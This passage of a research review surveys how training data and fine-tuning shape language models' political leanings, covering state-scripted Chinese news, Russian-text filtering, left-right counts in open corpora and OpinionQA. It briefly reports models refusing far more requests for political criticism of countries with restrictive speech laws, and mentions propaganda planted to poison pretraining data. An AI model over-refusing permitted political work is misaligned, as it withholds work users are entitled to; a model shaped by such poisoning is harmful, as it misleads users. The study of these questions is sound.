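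The models therefore very probably saw this wording in training. Some of it may have come from quotations or from people who had picked up official language, but the team also got models to reproduce some randomly chosen passages from scripted articles. Neither test shows that the text affects a model's answers to political questions.

### What happens when a model reads more of it

The third study tested that directly. The team continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese, on three different sets of documents:

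- scripted news articles
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, with similar topics, years and lengths
- ordinary CulturaX documents of similar length, without the ones that resembled state-coordinated media

Each set had 64,000 training examples, and the team saved a copy of the model after every 6,400. It then fine-tuned every copy to answer questions, using the same 6,706 mostly English examples. The team asked each copy 144 questions about China in Chinese, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than that of a Llama 2 model that had received only the fine-tuning. If 50 per cent of the answers were judged more favourable, that would mean no change.

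After 6,400 scripted articles, the score was almost 80 per cent. The other two sets also raised it, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After 64,000 examples, the model trained on scripted news answered no and described China as a democracy. The one trained on other state-controlled news also answered no but described the political system as a hybrid, while the one trained on ordinary web text still described China as autocratic.

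This is the paper's best evidence that state-scripted text can cause favourable answers, because the team controlled the training data. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effect in commercial models. The team trained the model on the articles without mixing in other documents, and did so at the end of pretraining, when text probably has more influence. In CulturaX, similar passages are scattered among 60 times as many other documents. The team got similar results with Llama 3.1, but the effect shrank when it translated the fine-tuning examples into Chinese. Heavier fine-tuning might remove more of the scripted news's influence.

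Scripted news had a larger effect on the model's answers than either of the other two sets of documents, ordinary Chinese web text and other news on similar subjects. These comparisons matter because people often write warmly about their own country, so Chinese-language text might be more favourable to China than English text is, even without state involvement. The experiment partly supports this simpler explanation, since training on ordinary Chinese web text also made the model's answers more favourable. Those answers included claims that Chinese local elections are fair and that China has a multi-party system.

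This comparison still has two problems. The topic categories, such as "local politics", were broad, so the scripted articles may have covered leaders and their achievements more often than the ordinary web text did. The ordinary web text also came from a censored internet. If censors had removed criticism from it, the state also caused some of that text's favourable effect, and subtracting that effect would understate the state's influence. The experiment can isolate the effect of scripting, but it has no sample of what Chinese people would write without censorship.

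### The same question in Chinese and English

Llama 2's answers changed most in Chinese and in languages that share characters with it. If commercial models had learned from state-coordinated media, they should therefore be more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, the team asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages and translated the answers so that each pair could be read in a single language. Nine research assistants, who did not know which language each answer was originally in, chose the one that reflected better on its subject. They chose the answer originally in Chinese 75.3 per cent of the time for questions about China and 52.8 per cent of the time, close to chance, for other questions.

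The second figure rules out the model simply being more positive about everything in Chinese. The team then repeated the test with more models, using other models as judges. The Chinese answer about China was more favourable 68.8 per cent of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6 for GPT-3.5, 84.0 for GPT-4o and 88.2 for Claude Opus. Several of the models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but showed no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. Official media might explain the kinder treatment of North Korea, which would not obviously follow from ordinary patriotism among Chinese writers.

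The fifth study replaced the researchers' questions with real ones that mention Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. It used 822 prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The gap between the languages remained, so it does not depend on the researchers' wording. But neither study can show where the gap comes from. It could reflect state media, the sincere views of people who write in Chinese, or fine-tuning that treats the two languages differently.

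### Press freedom in 37 countries

If national pride explained the gap, it should also appear in Danish and Swedish. The sixth study tested this in 37 countries, not including China. Each is home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of a national language, so its government's media policy can affect much of the text in that language. The team asked four models about each country, its institutions and its leaders, in English and in the national language, and compared the answers with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

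For countries with little press freedom, such as Turkmenistan and Vietnam, the models tended to be more favourable to those in power when answering in the national language. For the freest countries, the two Claude models showed almost no difference between the languages, and the GPT models were sometimes less favourable in the national language.

The team also checked whether some languages produce more favorable answers regardless of the subject. When it asked about the United States and China instead of the language's own country, the relationship with press freedom mostly disappeared. The main result also held with Spanish as the comparison language, and for three of the four models with Chinese.

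This is a good answer to the idea that people everywhere write more kindly about their own country. But it is a correlation across 37 countries, and countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways, including wealth and the amount of independent writing online. Media control causes some of these differences, so it is hard to say what a fair statistical adjustment would be.

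### Newer models and the role of fine-tuning

The models in the paper were old by the time it appeared, so the team repeated several of the studies on newer ones. *Model Audit*, on the project's website, covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All nine gave answers more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. This time the team left out questions that a model refused to answer in either language, which removed more than a fifth of the questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model.

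A small gap between a model's answers in different languages can mean that the model has absorbed little state influence or that the influence extends to every language. DeepSeek V4 Pro's small gap was among the more misleading results. Its Chinese answers about China were judged more favourable than its English ones only 59 per cent of the time, because the English answers were already very favourable. *Cross-Model Audit* therefore compares the models with one another on a common scale, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers ranked as the most favourable in both languages.

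Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports that the link with press freedom also holds for GPT-5.5. The research team says it has no evidence that governments were deliberately trying to influence language models through this route, but it expects them to try. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines how planted propaganda could survive developers' filters and enter pretraining data.

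Repeating the tests doesn't rule out fine-tuning as a cause of the gap, and separate evidence suggests that restrictive governments can affect models in other ways. *Multi-part case study on China's media* (Osmonbekov, 2026), a news report for Fortune, describes tests by the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up. Ten models refused an average of 34 per cent of requests for political criticism when the target was in a country with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14 per cent for freer countries. The testers were in Australia, where those laws do not apply. Two of the models refused nothing. Since developers use much of the same web text, such large differences between models probably come more from fine-tuning than from pretraining.

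The six studies make it very likely that state-coordinated text is in commercial training data, and the Llama experiment shows that such text can change a model's answers. They do not establish how much of the gap in commercial models this text causes. Measuring that would require training two large models on data that differs only in whether it includes this text.

### TildeOpen and the decision to filter

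A developer who accepts this evidence can respond by removing text. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter base model for 34 European languages, for which Tilde, a Latvian company, filtered Russian text more strictly than text in any other language.

They first removed websites on various blocklists, including Russian state outlets banned by the European Union. They say they were legally required to comply with those bans. In the remaining Russian text they still found a lot of anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian propaganda, as one would expect if official wording spreads in Russian the way it does in Chinese. They then sorted the Russian text into 200 clusters, using a statistical method that groups documents by the words they tend to share, and removed the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This took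 out about 5 per cent of the Russian documents.

Bergmanis and colleagues start from Russian law, under which publicly opposing the war in Ukraine can bring up to 15 years in prison and favourable public statements about LGBT people are effectively forbidden. Most Russian-language web text comes from Russia, so on these subjects it mainly contains the views that the law permits. They conclude that this imbalance results from suppression of other views, not from a consensus in society. They also cite the Pravda network, which published 3.6 million pro-Russian articles in 2024, apparently more to get them into training data than to reach human readers.

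This argument is better than calling the text wrong or offensive, because it gives a reason to distrust the frequencies in the data whichever side is right. It would not justify correcting a left-right imbalance in English-language text from countries where both sides can publish freely.

The obvious objection is that the filter replaces the Russian government's judgement with that of European authorities and a Latvian company. Someone had to decide which keywords looked dangerous, based on text that the team found objectionable. The filter also removes whole subjects, whatever the writer's position. Suppose the corpus has 900 Russian pages that support the war and 100 by exiles who oppose it. If all of them fall into the same cluster, the filter deletes the exiles' pages too. The Russian text becomes less one-sided only because almost none of it is about the war, and the model learns about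 the war almost entirely from other languages. Adding more writing by exiles, or giving it more weight, would address the suppression more directly, although someone would have to choose the weight.

Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost cultural nuance and public debate, for example from forums. They justify treating Russian differently by saying that the other languages in the corpus come from places where people can express a range of views on these subjects. But one of those languages is Turkish, and Waight and colleagues put Turkey in the lowest of their five press-freedom categories. A rule based on legal suppression would at least require checking the Turkish text too.

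If the team had left the Russian text alone, Russian law would have determined the balance of views instead. Whether the filter improved on that is unknown, because the team did not test the model for political bias, partly for lack of suitable tests in most of the model's languages. The team warns that the model may still reproduce Russian propaganda.

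## Political content counted in the training data of Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia

Researchers can count the political documents in a finished training corpus if the developer has published it. The current version of *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, by Ceron and colleagues, does this for three families of open models. Olmo 3 was trained on a corpus called Dolma 3 and, in midtraining, on a smaller one called Dolmino 3. Falcon 2, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, was trained on RefinedWeb. Pythia, a set of research models from the non-profit EleutherAI, was trained on the Pile. The team also examined two sets of fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, one of example conversations and one of preferred and rejected answers. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six collections.

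### Counting left and right

The corpora are too big to label in full, so the team drew random samples. It cites reservoir sampling, which needs only one pass through the data. To sample k documents, the software keeps the first k, then lets each later document (the nth) replace a randomly chosen one of the k with probability k/n. Every document has the same chance of selection, so a one-paragraph page counts as much as a book.

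Mislabeled documents are a bigger worry than sampling error, which is small at this scale. In an earlier round of the work, on Olmo 2, the sample from the main pretraining corpus had 299,915 documents, of which 12,790 leaned left and 4,644 leaned right. The ratio of left to right was 2.75, and another sample would probably give a ratio within 0.1 of that.

Two open language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, labelled each document left, right or neutral. They were instructed to consider vocabulary ("death tax" suggests the right, "estate tax" the left), agreement with party positions, and what the text emphasises or leaves out. "Left" meant a clear bias toward Democratic or progressive views, and "right" a clear bias toward Republican or conservative ones. If one model chose neutral and the other chose left or right, the document got the left or right label. If one chose left and the other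 chose right, the document got Gemma's label.

The team tested the models on news articles that two political experts had rated from 1 (very left) to 7 (very right). On its own, Qwen identified 51 per cent of the left-leaning articles and 73 per cent of the right-leaning ones. Gemma identified 50 and 68 per cent. The models often labelled the left-leaning articles they missed as neutral.

Suppose a corpus of 100,000 documents has 2,000 that lean left and 1,000 that lean right. At the rates in the test, Qwen would count about 1,010 left-leaning and 730 right-leaning documents, which lowers the ratio from 2 to 1.4. Qwen also mislabeled some neutral documents in the test, about equally many as left and as right. If it wrongly added 500 neutral documents to each side, the ratio would fall to 1.2. Both errors make a left-leaning majority look smaller than it is, provided the error rates for news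 articles also apply to web pages.

On average, 5.4 per cent of the pretraining documents took a side. The four pretraining corpora had between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. Fewer of the fine-tuning documents took a side (2.46 per cent), but the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning ones was much higher, at about 6.3 for the example conversations and 4.5 for the preferred and rejected answers. One common topic among the political documents in the fine-tuning data has the keywords "request", "assistant", "harmful", "stereotypes" and "respectful", so some of the documents the classifier counts as political probably show an assistant declining to stereotype a group of people.

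The team also checked the pretraining result by matching web addresses to 94 news outlets. Left-leaning outlets supplied 86 per cent of the matched documents in RefinedWeb, 85 per cent in Dolma 3 and 80 per cent in Dolmino 3. This adds less support than it seems to, because 74 of the 94 outlets were left-leaning. A corpus with the same number of documents from every outlet would have scored 79 per cent. The check also used only documents that the classifier had already labelled left or right.

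*New Research Shows AI Systems That Shape Public Discourse Face Growing Risk* (2026), a press release from the American political groups PSG Consulting and Innovating for the Public Good, claims the opposite skew, because centre-left outlets block AI crawlers far more often than conservative ones. Both findings could be right, since Ceron and colleagues counted text that developers already have, and blocking crawlers doesn't remove it.

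### Stances on eight policy issues

To compare data with models, the team needed something more specific than left and right. It chose eight policy issues, selected documents close in meaning to statements about each one, and had a language model judge whether each document supported the policy, opposed it or did neither. The table gives the share of supportive documents among those that took a position, calculated from the study's counts for two of the corpora.

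| Policy | Side that usually supports it | Support in RefinedWeb (%) | Support in the Pile (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | Left | 79 | 77 |
| Liberal society (such as minority rights) | Left | 76 | 75 |
| Expanded welfare state | Left | 68 | 68 |
| Open foreign policy | Left | 61 | 59 |
| Restrictive migration policy | Right | 46 | 46 |
| Law and order | Right | 43 | 42 |
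| Restrictive financial policy (such as budget cuts) | Right | 29 | 27 |
| Liberal economic policy (such as deregulation) | Right | 26 | 27 |

The left-wing position has a majority on every issue, though only a narrow one on migration. The team then prompted each model with 239 political statements, each in 72 versions, and sampled 30 answers per version, for a total of 516,240 answers per model. Base models gave weaker and less consistent answers than fine-tuned ones, a problem that affects most attempts to question base models.

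The team calculated a correlation coefficient, r, across the eight issues for each pair of model and dataset. An r of 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship between the model's stances and the data's, and 0 means no linear relationship. The average r was 0.88. It was 0.92 for Olmo 3's base model with Dolma 3, 0.91 for the same model with Dolmino 3, 0.88 for Falcon 2 with RefinedWeb, and 0.66 for Pythia with the Pile.

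Eight points are few. The usual test calculates

t = r · √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

where n is the number of points. With eight points, t has to exceed 2.45 for the result to be statistically significant. Pythia's t is 2.15, so its correlation could be an accident. Olmo 3's is 5.7, which makes chance an unlikely explanation, but its true correlation could still be anywhere from 0.62 to 0.99.

The eight issues also divide evenly into four left-wing and four right-wing policies. A model that gave every left-wing policy the same high score and every right-wing policy the same low score would have a correlation of 0.91 with the RefinedWeb column, which is higher than Falcon 2's. The high coefficients therefore mostly show that the models lean the same way as their data. They are much weaker evidence that a model has learned how strongly its data favours each policy, although law and order has one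 of the weakest stances in both the models and the data.

The correlations also don't show that models reproduce the proportions in their data. A model that doubled every majority's lead, turning 60 per cent support into 70 and 40 into 30, would still have a correlation of exactly 1.

The study also can't show that a model resembles its own corpus more than another model's. The stances in RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997, so Falcon 2's stances must correlate at about 0.84 or more with those in the Pile, which is Pythia's training data. Because the stances in the two corpora are nearly identical, Pythia's lower score must come from its answers, many of which were invalid. Ceron and colleagues conclude from the similarity between corpora that filtering and curation largely preserve political direction. But these corpora all draw heavily on Common Crawl, so their agreement can't show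 whether other ways of collecting text would have produced the same lean.

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) made a similar comparison using 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. The models' leanings strongly reflected those in their training data but did not correlate strongly with public opinion in surveys. This is evidence against the expectation that a base model will automatically reflect public opinion.

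Researchers can also study base models without asking them questions. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) measured how well five base models and the fine-tuned version of each predict what parties write and say. The measure was perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to the words that come next. For manifestos in ten languages, Lerner and Yvon ranked five families of parties from 0 (hardest to predict) to 4 (easiest), so a model that predicted all five equally well would average 2 for each. In the base models, social democrats averaged 3.0 to 3.3, conservatives 2.4 to 2.6, parties further left 1.8 to 2.2, and nationalists 0.4 to 0.7.

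This looks more like an advantage for large established parties than for the left. A party's text can also be easy to predict because it relies on stock phrases, which does not necessarily mean that the model's output would favor the party's views. But fine-tuning barely changed the pattern. Across parties in the European Parliament, the perplexities of base and fine-tuned models correlated at 0.99, so the cause of the differences is probably already present after pretraining.

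### Experiments that change the text

Ceron and colleagues say that their correlations do not show causation. A model might get its stances mainly from a small, influential part of the corpus, while the rest happens to lean the same way. Olmo 3's base model also saw some instruction data in midtraining, so its answers may partly reflect text written for assistants. The Llama experiment with scripted Chinese news avoided these problems by changing the training text, and other researchers have done the same with left-leaning and right-leaning text.

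In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of two small early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news sites or Reddit. They gave each model the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements with an economic and a social scale, each running from −10 to 10. Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. The largest shift was RoBERTa's after left-leaning Reddit text, from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale, but most shifts were small. More partisan text and more passes through it did not push RoBERTa to the extremes.

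The models could barely answer the questions. Given the statement that a mother's first duty is to be a homemaker, GPT-2 wrote about the diversity of women entrepreneurs and the hiring of white men, and separate software had to classify the reply as agreement or disagreement. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that critics consider the test vague, badly scored and biased toward libertarian answers.

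But some effects did not depend on the questionnaire. After further training to detect hate speech, the versions of RoBERTa trained on left-leaning text were generally better at detecting hatred of Black and LGBTQ people, while those trained on right-leaning text were better at detecting hatred of white people. The differences were mostly a few percentage points or less.

A newer experiment used more capable models and controlled the difference in training text more closely. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok model. Both sets of articles covered the same 52,304 subjects. The models then debated simulated users who argued for the same positions, some from left-wing values and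 others from right-wing values. For example, one user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and another because the state should do less.

After training on Wikipedia, the 8-billion-parameter model accepted the left-wing users' arguments 13.1 percentage points more often. After training on Grokipedia, it accepted them 1.2 points less often. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the gap was 8.6 points after Wikipedia and 0.1 after Grokipedia. The choice of source text clearly caused the difference, but politics may not have been the only relevant feature of the text, because encyclopedias written by people and by a language model differ in other ways too. The training was also concentrated on these articles, as in the Llama experiment, so we can infer little about ordinary pretraining from the size of the effect.

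Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, fine-tuned base models on answers to survey questions that divide two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, and raised one group's share of the answers from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10. On questions covered in training, the models' answers followed the mix of training answers but were more lopsided. Letting the models reason before answering brought their answers closer to the mix. On other questions, their answers moved in the same direction but by less, and changed little once one group had more than about 70 per cent of the training answers.

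A model that already has a leaning may keep some of it after training on balanced text. Liu and colleagues found that a balanced set of example answers could remove an existing preference, but training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers often left most of it in place. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), a model chose left-wing options 70 per cent of the time before fine-tuning, 42 per cent after training on right-leaning economic data, 86 per cent after left-leaning data, and 59 per cent after balanced data.

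These experiments make it likely that the political content of pretraining data affects models. Nobody has trained two large models from scratch on corpora that differ only in their ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning text, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Where is the centre?

The ratios also depend on where "left" ends and "neutral" begins. Suppose the leanings of documents follow a bell curve, and a classifier labels as left or right only those more than two standard deviations from the centre. Each label then covers 2.3 per cent of the documents, a ratio of 1. If the classifier's centre moves to the right by 0.12 standard deviations, 3.0 per cent are labelled left and 1.7 per cent right, a ratio of 1.77. A move of 0.2 gives a ratio of about 2.6. So the study's whole range for pretraining data could come from small differences of opinion about where the centre is, even if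 the text were the same.

Real documents may not follow a bell curve, but counts from the tails of a distribution are usually this sensitive. Comparisons between collections are more reliable than any single ratio because they use the same classifier and the same centre. One such comparison is the finding that the political documents in the fine-tuning data lean further left than those in the pretraining data.

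This study places the political centre by American standards. Its welfare category includes public healthcare, so a British Conservative who defends the National Health Service could count as left-wing. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025) describes the same limitation in the datasets it collected for training political classifiers, where "left" mostly means the views of American liberals and Democrats.

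Using language models as judges may also shift what counts as the political centre. *Polistemics* (2026), which tested how models relay political information, found that Germany's centre-left SPD was closest to the models' own neutral style and the far-right AfD was furthest. If Qwen and Gemma have a similar centre, they will label mildly left-wing articles neutral, which would explain why they missed so many. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) tries to limit this problem by using judges with different political leanings.

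A model's apparent political position also depends on the test. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) used Swiss political questions and found that models looked progressive or centrist depending on the test, and that most now agreed more with the centrist and liberal parties than with the Social Democrats and Greens. *Clash of Languages* (2026) compared 16 languages and found that the models' neutral point shifts with the topic and the language of the prompt.

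Even if people agreed on the political centre, it isn't obvious which ratio would be neutral. Data that represents voters would have to match a particular electorate in a particular year, while unaltered data has whatever ratio the web has. Lerner and Yvon's standard of fairness, that a model should predict every party's texts equally well, doesn't specify a ratio. Equal numbers on each side would take heavy editing. For example, RefinedWeb's sample has 839 documents that support environmental protection and 217 that oppose it, so a developer would have to repeat each opposing document about four times.

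Ceron and colleagues do not recommend this. They think real political neutrality is impossible, because giving every opinion an equal chance could mean giving one to defences of Nazism, and could violate constitutions or human rights. Instead, they ask developers to document the political make-up of their data so that others can trace a model's behaviour back to it.

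## OpinionQA: opinions measured before and after fine-tuning

Researchers can use opinion polls to check which people a model's answers resemble. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) did this in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, and the idea that base models are neutral owes a lot to their study. They built a set of poll questions called OpinionQA and compared nine models with the American public. When Stanford's institute introduced the study, it wrote that a system for predicting words should be expected to reflect popular opinion.

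### From a poll question to a score

The 1,498 questions come from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, on topics from abortion to automation. Pew records its respondents' demographics, so the team could calculate the answers to each question for the whole public and for each of 60 groups, such as Democrats, widowed people or people aged 65 and over.

As far as the team could tell from what the companies had published, four of the models were base models: ada and davinci from OpenAI, and j1-grande and j1-jumbo from AI21 Labs. The other five were fine-tuned.

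Each model received a question with its lettered answers and no other context. The team recorded the probability the model gave to each letter as the next token, excluded the option to refuse, and rescaled the other probabilities to add up to 1. A model that gives 0.3 to A, 0.1 to B and 0.6 to words that aren't answers counts as 75 per cent A and 25 per cent B. This method extracts an opinion even from a base model whose written reply would have been irrelevant.

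Most of the answers have an order, such as "a great deal" to "not at all", and a good measure should treat a near miss as better than a complete reversal. The team therefore used the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one set of answers into another. Moving everyone by one option counts as 1. For a question with N options, the score is

1 − W / (N − 1)

where W is the distance and N − 1 is the largest distance possible. The final score is the average over all questions, and 1 means a perfect match.

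Suppose the public splits 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent over four options, and a model puts all its probability on the first. To match the public, 30 per cent of the probability must move one step, 20 per cent two steps and 10 per cent three steps. The distance is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1, and the score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. A model that gives each option 25 per cent has a distance of 0.5 and a score of 0.83. So a score of 0.8 is less impressive than it sounds, and a model that puts too much probability on the most popular answer can score lower than one that spreads it evenly.

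### The contrast that made the study famous

The table gives each model's score against three groups of Americans.

| Model | Type | Very conservative | Moderate | Very liberal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| j1-grande | Base | 0.805 | 0.810 | 0.780 |
| j1-jumbo | Base | 0.797 | 0.814 | 0.785 |
| ada | Base | 0.811 | 0.822 | 0.791 |
| davinci | Base | 0.772 | 0.792 | 0.768 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta | Fine-tuned | 0.778 | 0.804 | 0.782 |
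| text-ada-001 | Fine-tuned | 0.702 | 0.706 | 0.688 |
| text-davinci-001 | Fine-tuned | 0.697 | 0.716 | 0.708 |
| text-davinci-002 | Fine-tuned | 0.734 | 0.763 | 0.761 |
| text-davinci-003 | Fine-tuned | 0.661 | 0.705 | 0.711 |

The base models are about equally close to both ends of the political spectrum, while text-davinci-003, the newest of the OpenAI models, is clearly closer to liberals. The best-matching income group also changes, from people who earn less than $30,000 for the base models to those who earn $100,000 or more for text-davinci-003.

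Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the base models resemble one another because they all learned from snapshots of the internet, and so from similar pools of writers. OpenAI's fine-tuned models best match groups that resemble the workers OpenAI said it hired to judge answers for an earlier model. Those workers were mostly young and had degrees. The team does not claim that these workers caused the shift, because OpenAI has not disclosed who worked on its commercial models.

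The table doesn't show that fine-tuning moved OpenAI's models towards liberals. Text-davinci-003 is further than davinci from every group, including very liberal people (0.711, compared with 0.768 for davinci), and the difference is about twice as large for very conservative people. The base models aren't perfectly balanced either. The gap between very liberal and very conservative people is half as large for j1-grande as for text-davinci-003, and in the opposite direction, though the researchers warn that j1-grande may have had some fine-tuning.

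Much of the fall in the scores probably comes from overconfidence. On most questions text-davinci-003 gives more than 99 per cent of its probability to a single option, like the first model in the example above. When the team exaggerated each group's most common answers, text-davinci-003 matched the exaggerated liberals and moderates better than the real ones. Its answers showed 99 per cent approval of Joe Biden, for example, a level no large group of Democrats would reach. Its leaning also varied by subject, and on religion it was closest to conservatives.

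The base models still didn't represent the public well. Each of the 60 groups had opinions closer to those of the overall American public than any of the nine models did. Most of the models matched the public about as poorly as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. All nine, base and fine-tuned, were a poor match for people aged 65 and over, widowed people and those who often attend religious services. OpenAI had reported hiring almost nobody over 65 to judge answers, which could explain this result for its fine-tuned models but not for the models that had no such judges.

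The team also told models which group to imitate, using 500 contentious questions and 22 groups. This usually brought the answers somewhat closer to the group's, but by about the same amount for every group, so the models still imitated some groups better than others.

### How "equally distant" became "neutral"

A model that is about equally far from conservatives and liberals can seem neutral, and later papers have often summarised the evidence as showing that fine-tuning adds the political slant. Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025) write in *Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* that studies have shown fine-tuned models to lean further left than their base models, though their own experiments compare only finished products.

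Rozado's 2024 questionnaires, which placed five base models near the centre, helped to establish the idea of a neutral baseline. Rozado pointed out that a test-taker can score near the centre either by holding moderate views on most questions or by giving strong left-wing and right-wing answers that cancel out. Someone who wants to nationalise the banks and abolish income tax could get the same score as a moderate. Rozado thought the base models' scores came from answers that cancelled out. Their scores also varied more when they retook a test, typically by 18 per cent of the average score, compared with 7 per cent for the assistants.

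Others tend to leave out these doubts when they cite the result. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the base models in Rozado's study "remain comparatively neutral" but does not mention the incoherent answers. Oddly, the paper says in the same paragraph that language models are not value-neutral and absorb political orientations from internet text.

Rozado has since produced evidence against the simple version. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, used three methods that let models write freely:

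- comparing the models' wording with two-word phrases that Democrats or Republicans in Congress use unusually often
- having another model judge whether their policy recommendations leaned left or right
- measuring how warmly they wrote about 290 politicians, judges and journalists

All three showed a mild left-wing lean in the base models and a stronger one in the assistants. But the base models scored at the centre on political questionnaires. Rozado thinks this may be because their incoherent answers hide a weak preference.

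The evidence from phrases is the easiest to doubt, because Democrats' favourites, such as "domestic violence" and "health insurance", may be more common in everyday English than Republican favourites such as "balanced budget". A base model that writes ordinary English could then look slightly Democratic. This is less of a problem for the other two methods, but both used GPT-4o mini as the judge, which may have its own leaning. Rozado also allows that the mild lean could be a product of noisy text. Still, the finding fits with a later one by Ceron and colleagues, that Olmo 3's base model already leaned the same way as its pretraining data.

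### Neutral answers after fine-tuning

"Neutral" can also describe a model that declines to take sides, and by this measure fine-tuned models are more neutral than base models. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 4,600 posts on X by politicians from the ruling and opposition sides in 23 countries. A model identifies each post's main position and says whether it supports or opposes that position, is neutral, or is unsure. The benchmark uses five wordings of the question to also measure how often the model's answers agree.

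The table shows the results for three base models, each followed by the result for its fine-tuned version.

| Model | Neutral answers (%) | Agreement between answers (%) | Agreement without neutral and unsure answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.1 → 22.1 | 60.8 → 49.5 | 67.8 → 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 → 11.4 | 56.9 → 61.7 | 70.1 → 73.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5.1 → 16.2 | 56.5 → 54.2 | 63.0 → 70.3 |

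Fine-tuning made Llama more consistent and Gemma much less consistent. Gemma's drop comes mostly from answers that are neutral under one wording and take a side under another, since it disappears when Osman and colleagues leave out neutral and unsure answers. The researchers suggest that the rise in neutral answers may reflect developers' efforts to make their models more even-handed.

The base models took a side on nearly every post, so they were hardly neutral. But their views may not have been firm, since about a third of their answers conflicted even when neutral answers were excluded. The published comparison covers only how often and how consistently the base models took sides, so we can't tell from it whether fine-tuning moved them to the left or right.

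An experiment by Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) in *Value Drifts* shows more clearly where the neutral answers come from. They fine-tuned the same base models on two public datasets, WildChat (the collection of ChatGPT conversations) and Alpaca (instructions and answers written by a language model). They regularly asked the models 550 open questions on topics such as immigration and abortion.

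After training on WildChat, a small Llama 3 model was 38 percentage points more likely to take a neutral stance on immigration, and most of the change came in the first tenth of training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca instead, it became barely more neutral but 15 points more likely to support immigration. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat made the model more neutral because its answers come from GPT-3.5, which often avoided taking a position.

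Further training on preferred and rejected answers changed the models' stances much less. The two answers in ordinary datasets usually take nearly the same position, so a model learns little about which position to prefer. When the team trained models on a dataset it had built so that the positions differed, the stances did change.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning can determine how a model answers political questions, and that different fine-tuning datasets can give the same base model different apparent politics. It doesn't show how much pretraining contributes, because the team did not vary the pretraining data.

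*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) goes further and argues that geopolitical bias begins in post-training. It measures how much the base and fine-tuned versions of seven model families favour particular countries. In six families, the differences between countries grew after fine-tuning. For Qwen, the spread rose from 3.9 to 30.3 percentage points. Models from all three Western developers became less favourable to China, while those from three of the four Chinese developers became more favourable.

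This pattern would be hard to explain by the web text that these developers share. But fine-tuning could have brought out something the base models had already learned. The paper's results on language give some reason for caution. Five of the seven fine-tuned models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, but the researchers could not statistically separate this difference from the trend in the base models. At least part of the similar gap that Waight and colleagues found in commercial models could therefore come from pretraining.

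### Which countries' answers the models resemble

OpinionQA covers only Americans. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) placed five of OpenAI's models on a map of the world's cultural values, where they were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was nearest to Finland, Andorra and the Netherlands, and furthest from Jordan, Libya and Ghana. The map has only two dimensions, and each position depends on ten survey questions, according to *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), which repeated the method. More importantly, a finished model's position can't show whether it came from pretraining or fine-tuning.

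Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared the answers of base and fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral with national responses to 245 poll questions asked in seven countries. All the models agreed more with Nigerians than with Americans before fine-tuning, and more with Americans afterwards. For Llama 2, Nigeria's lead of 2.5 percentage points became an American lead of 3.5 points. The American lead over Jordan grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points and the lead over China from 1.4 to 3.1, with no significant change relative to Germany or Australia.

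The base models' match with Nigeria may have little to do with Nigeria. Mostly English web text is unlikely to have taught a model Nigerian opinions in particular, and a model that spreads its probability widely over the answers will tend to match whichever population is most divided.

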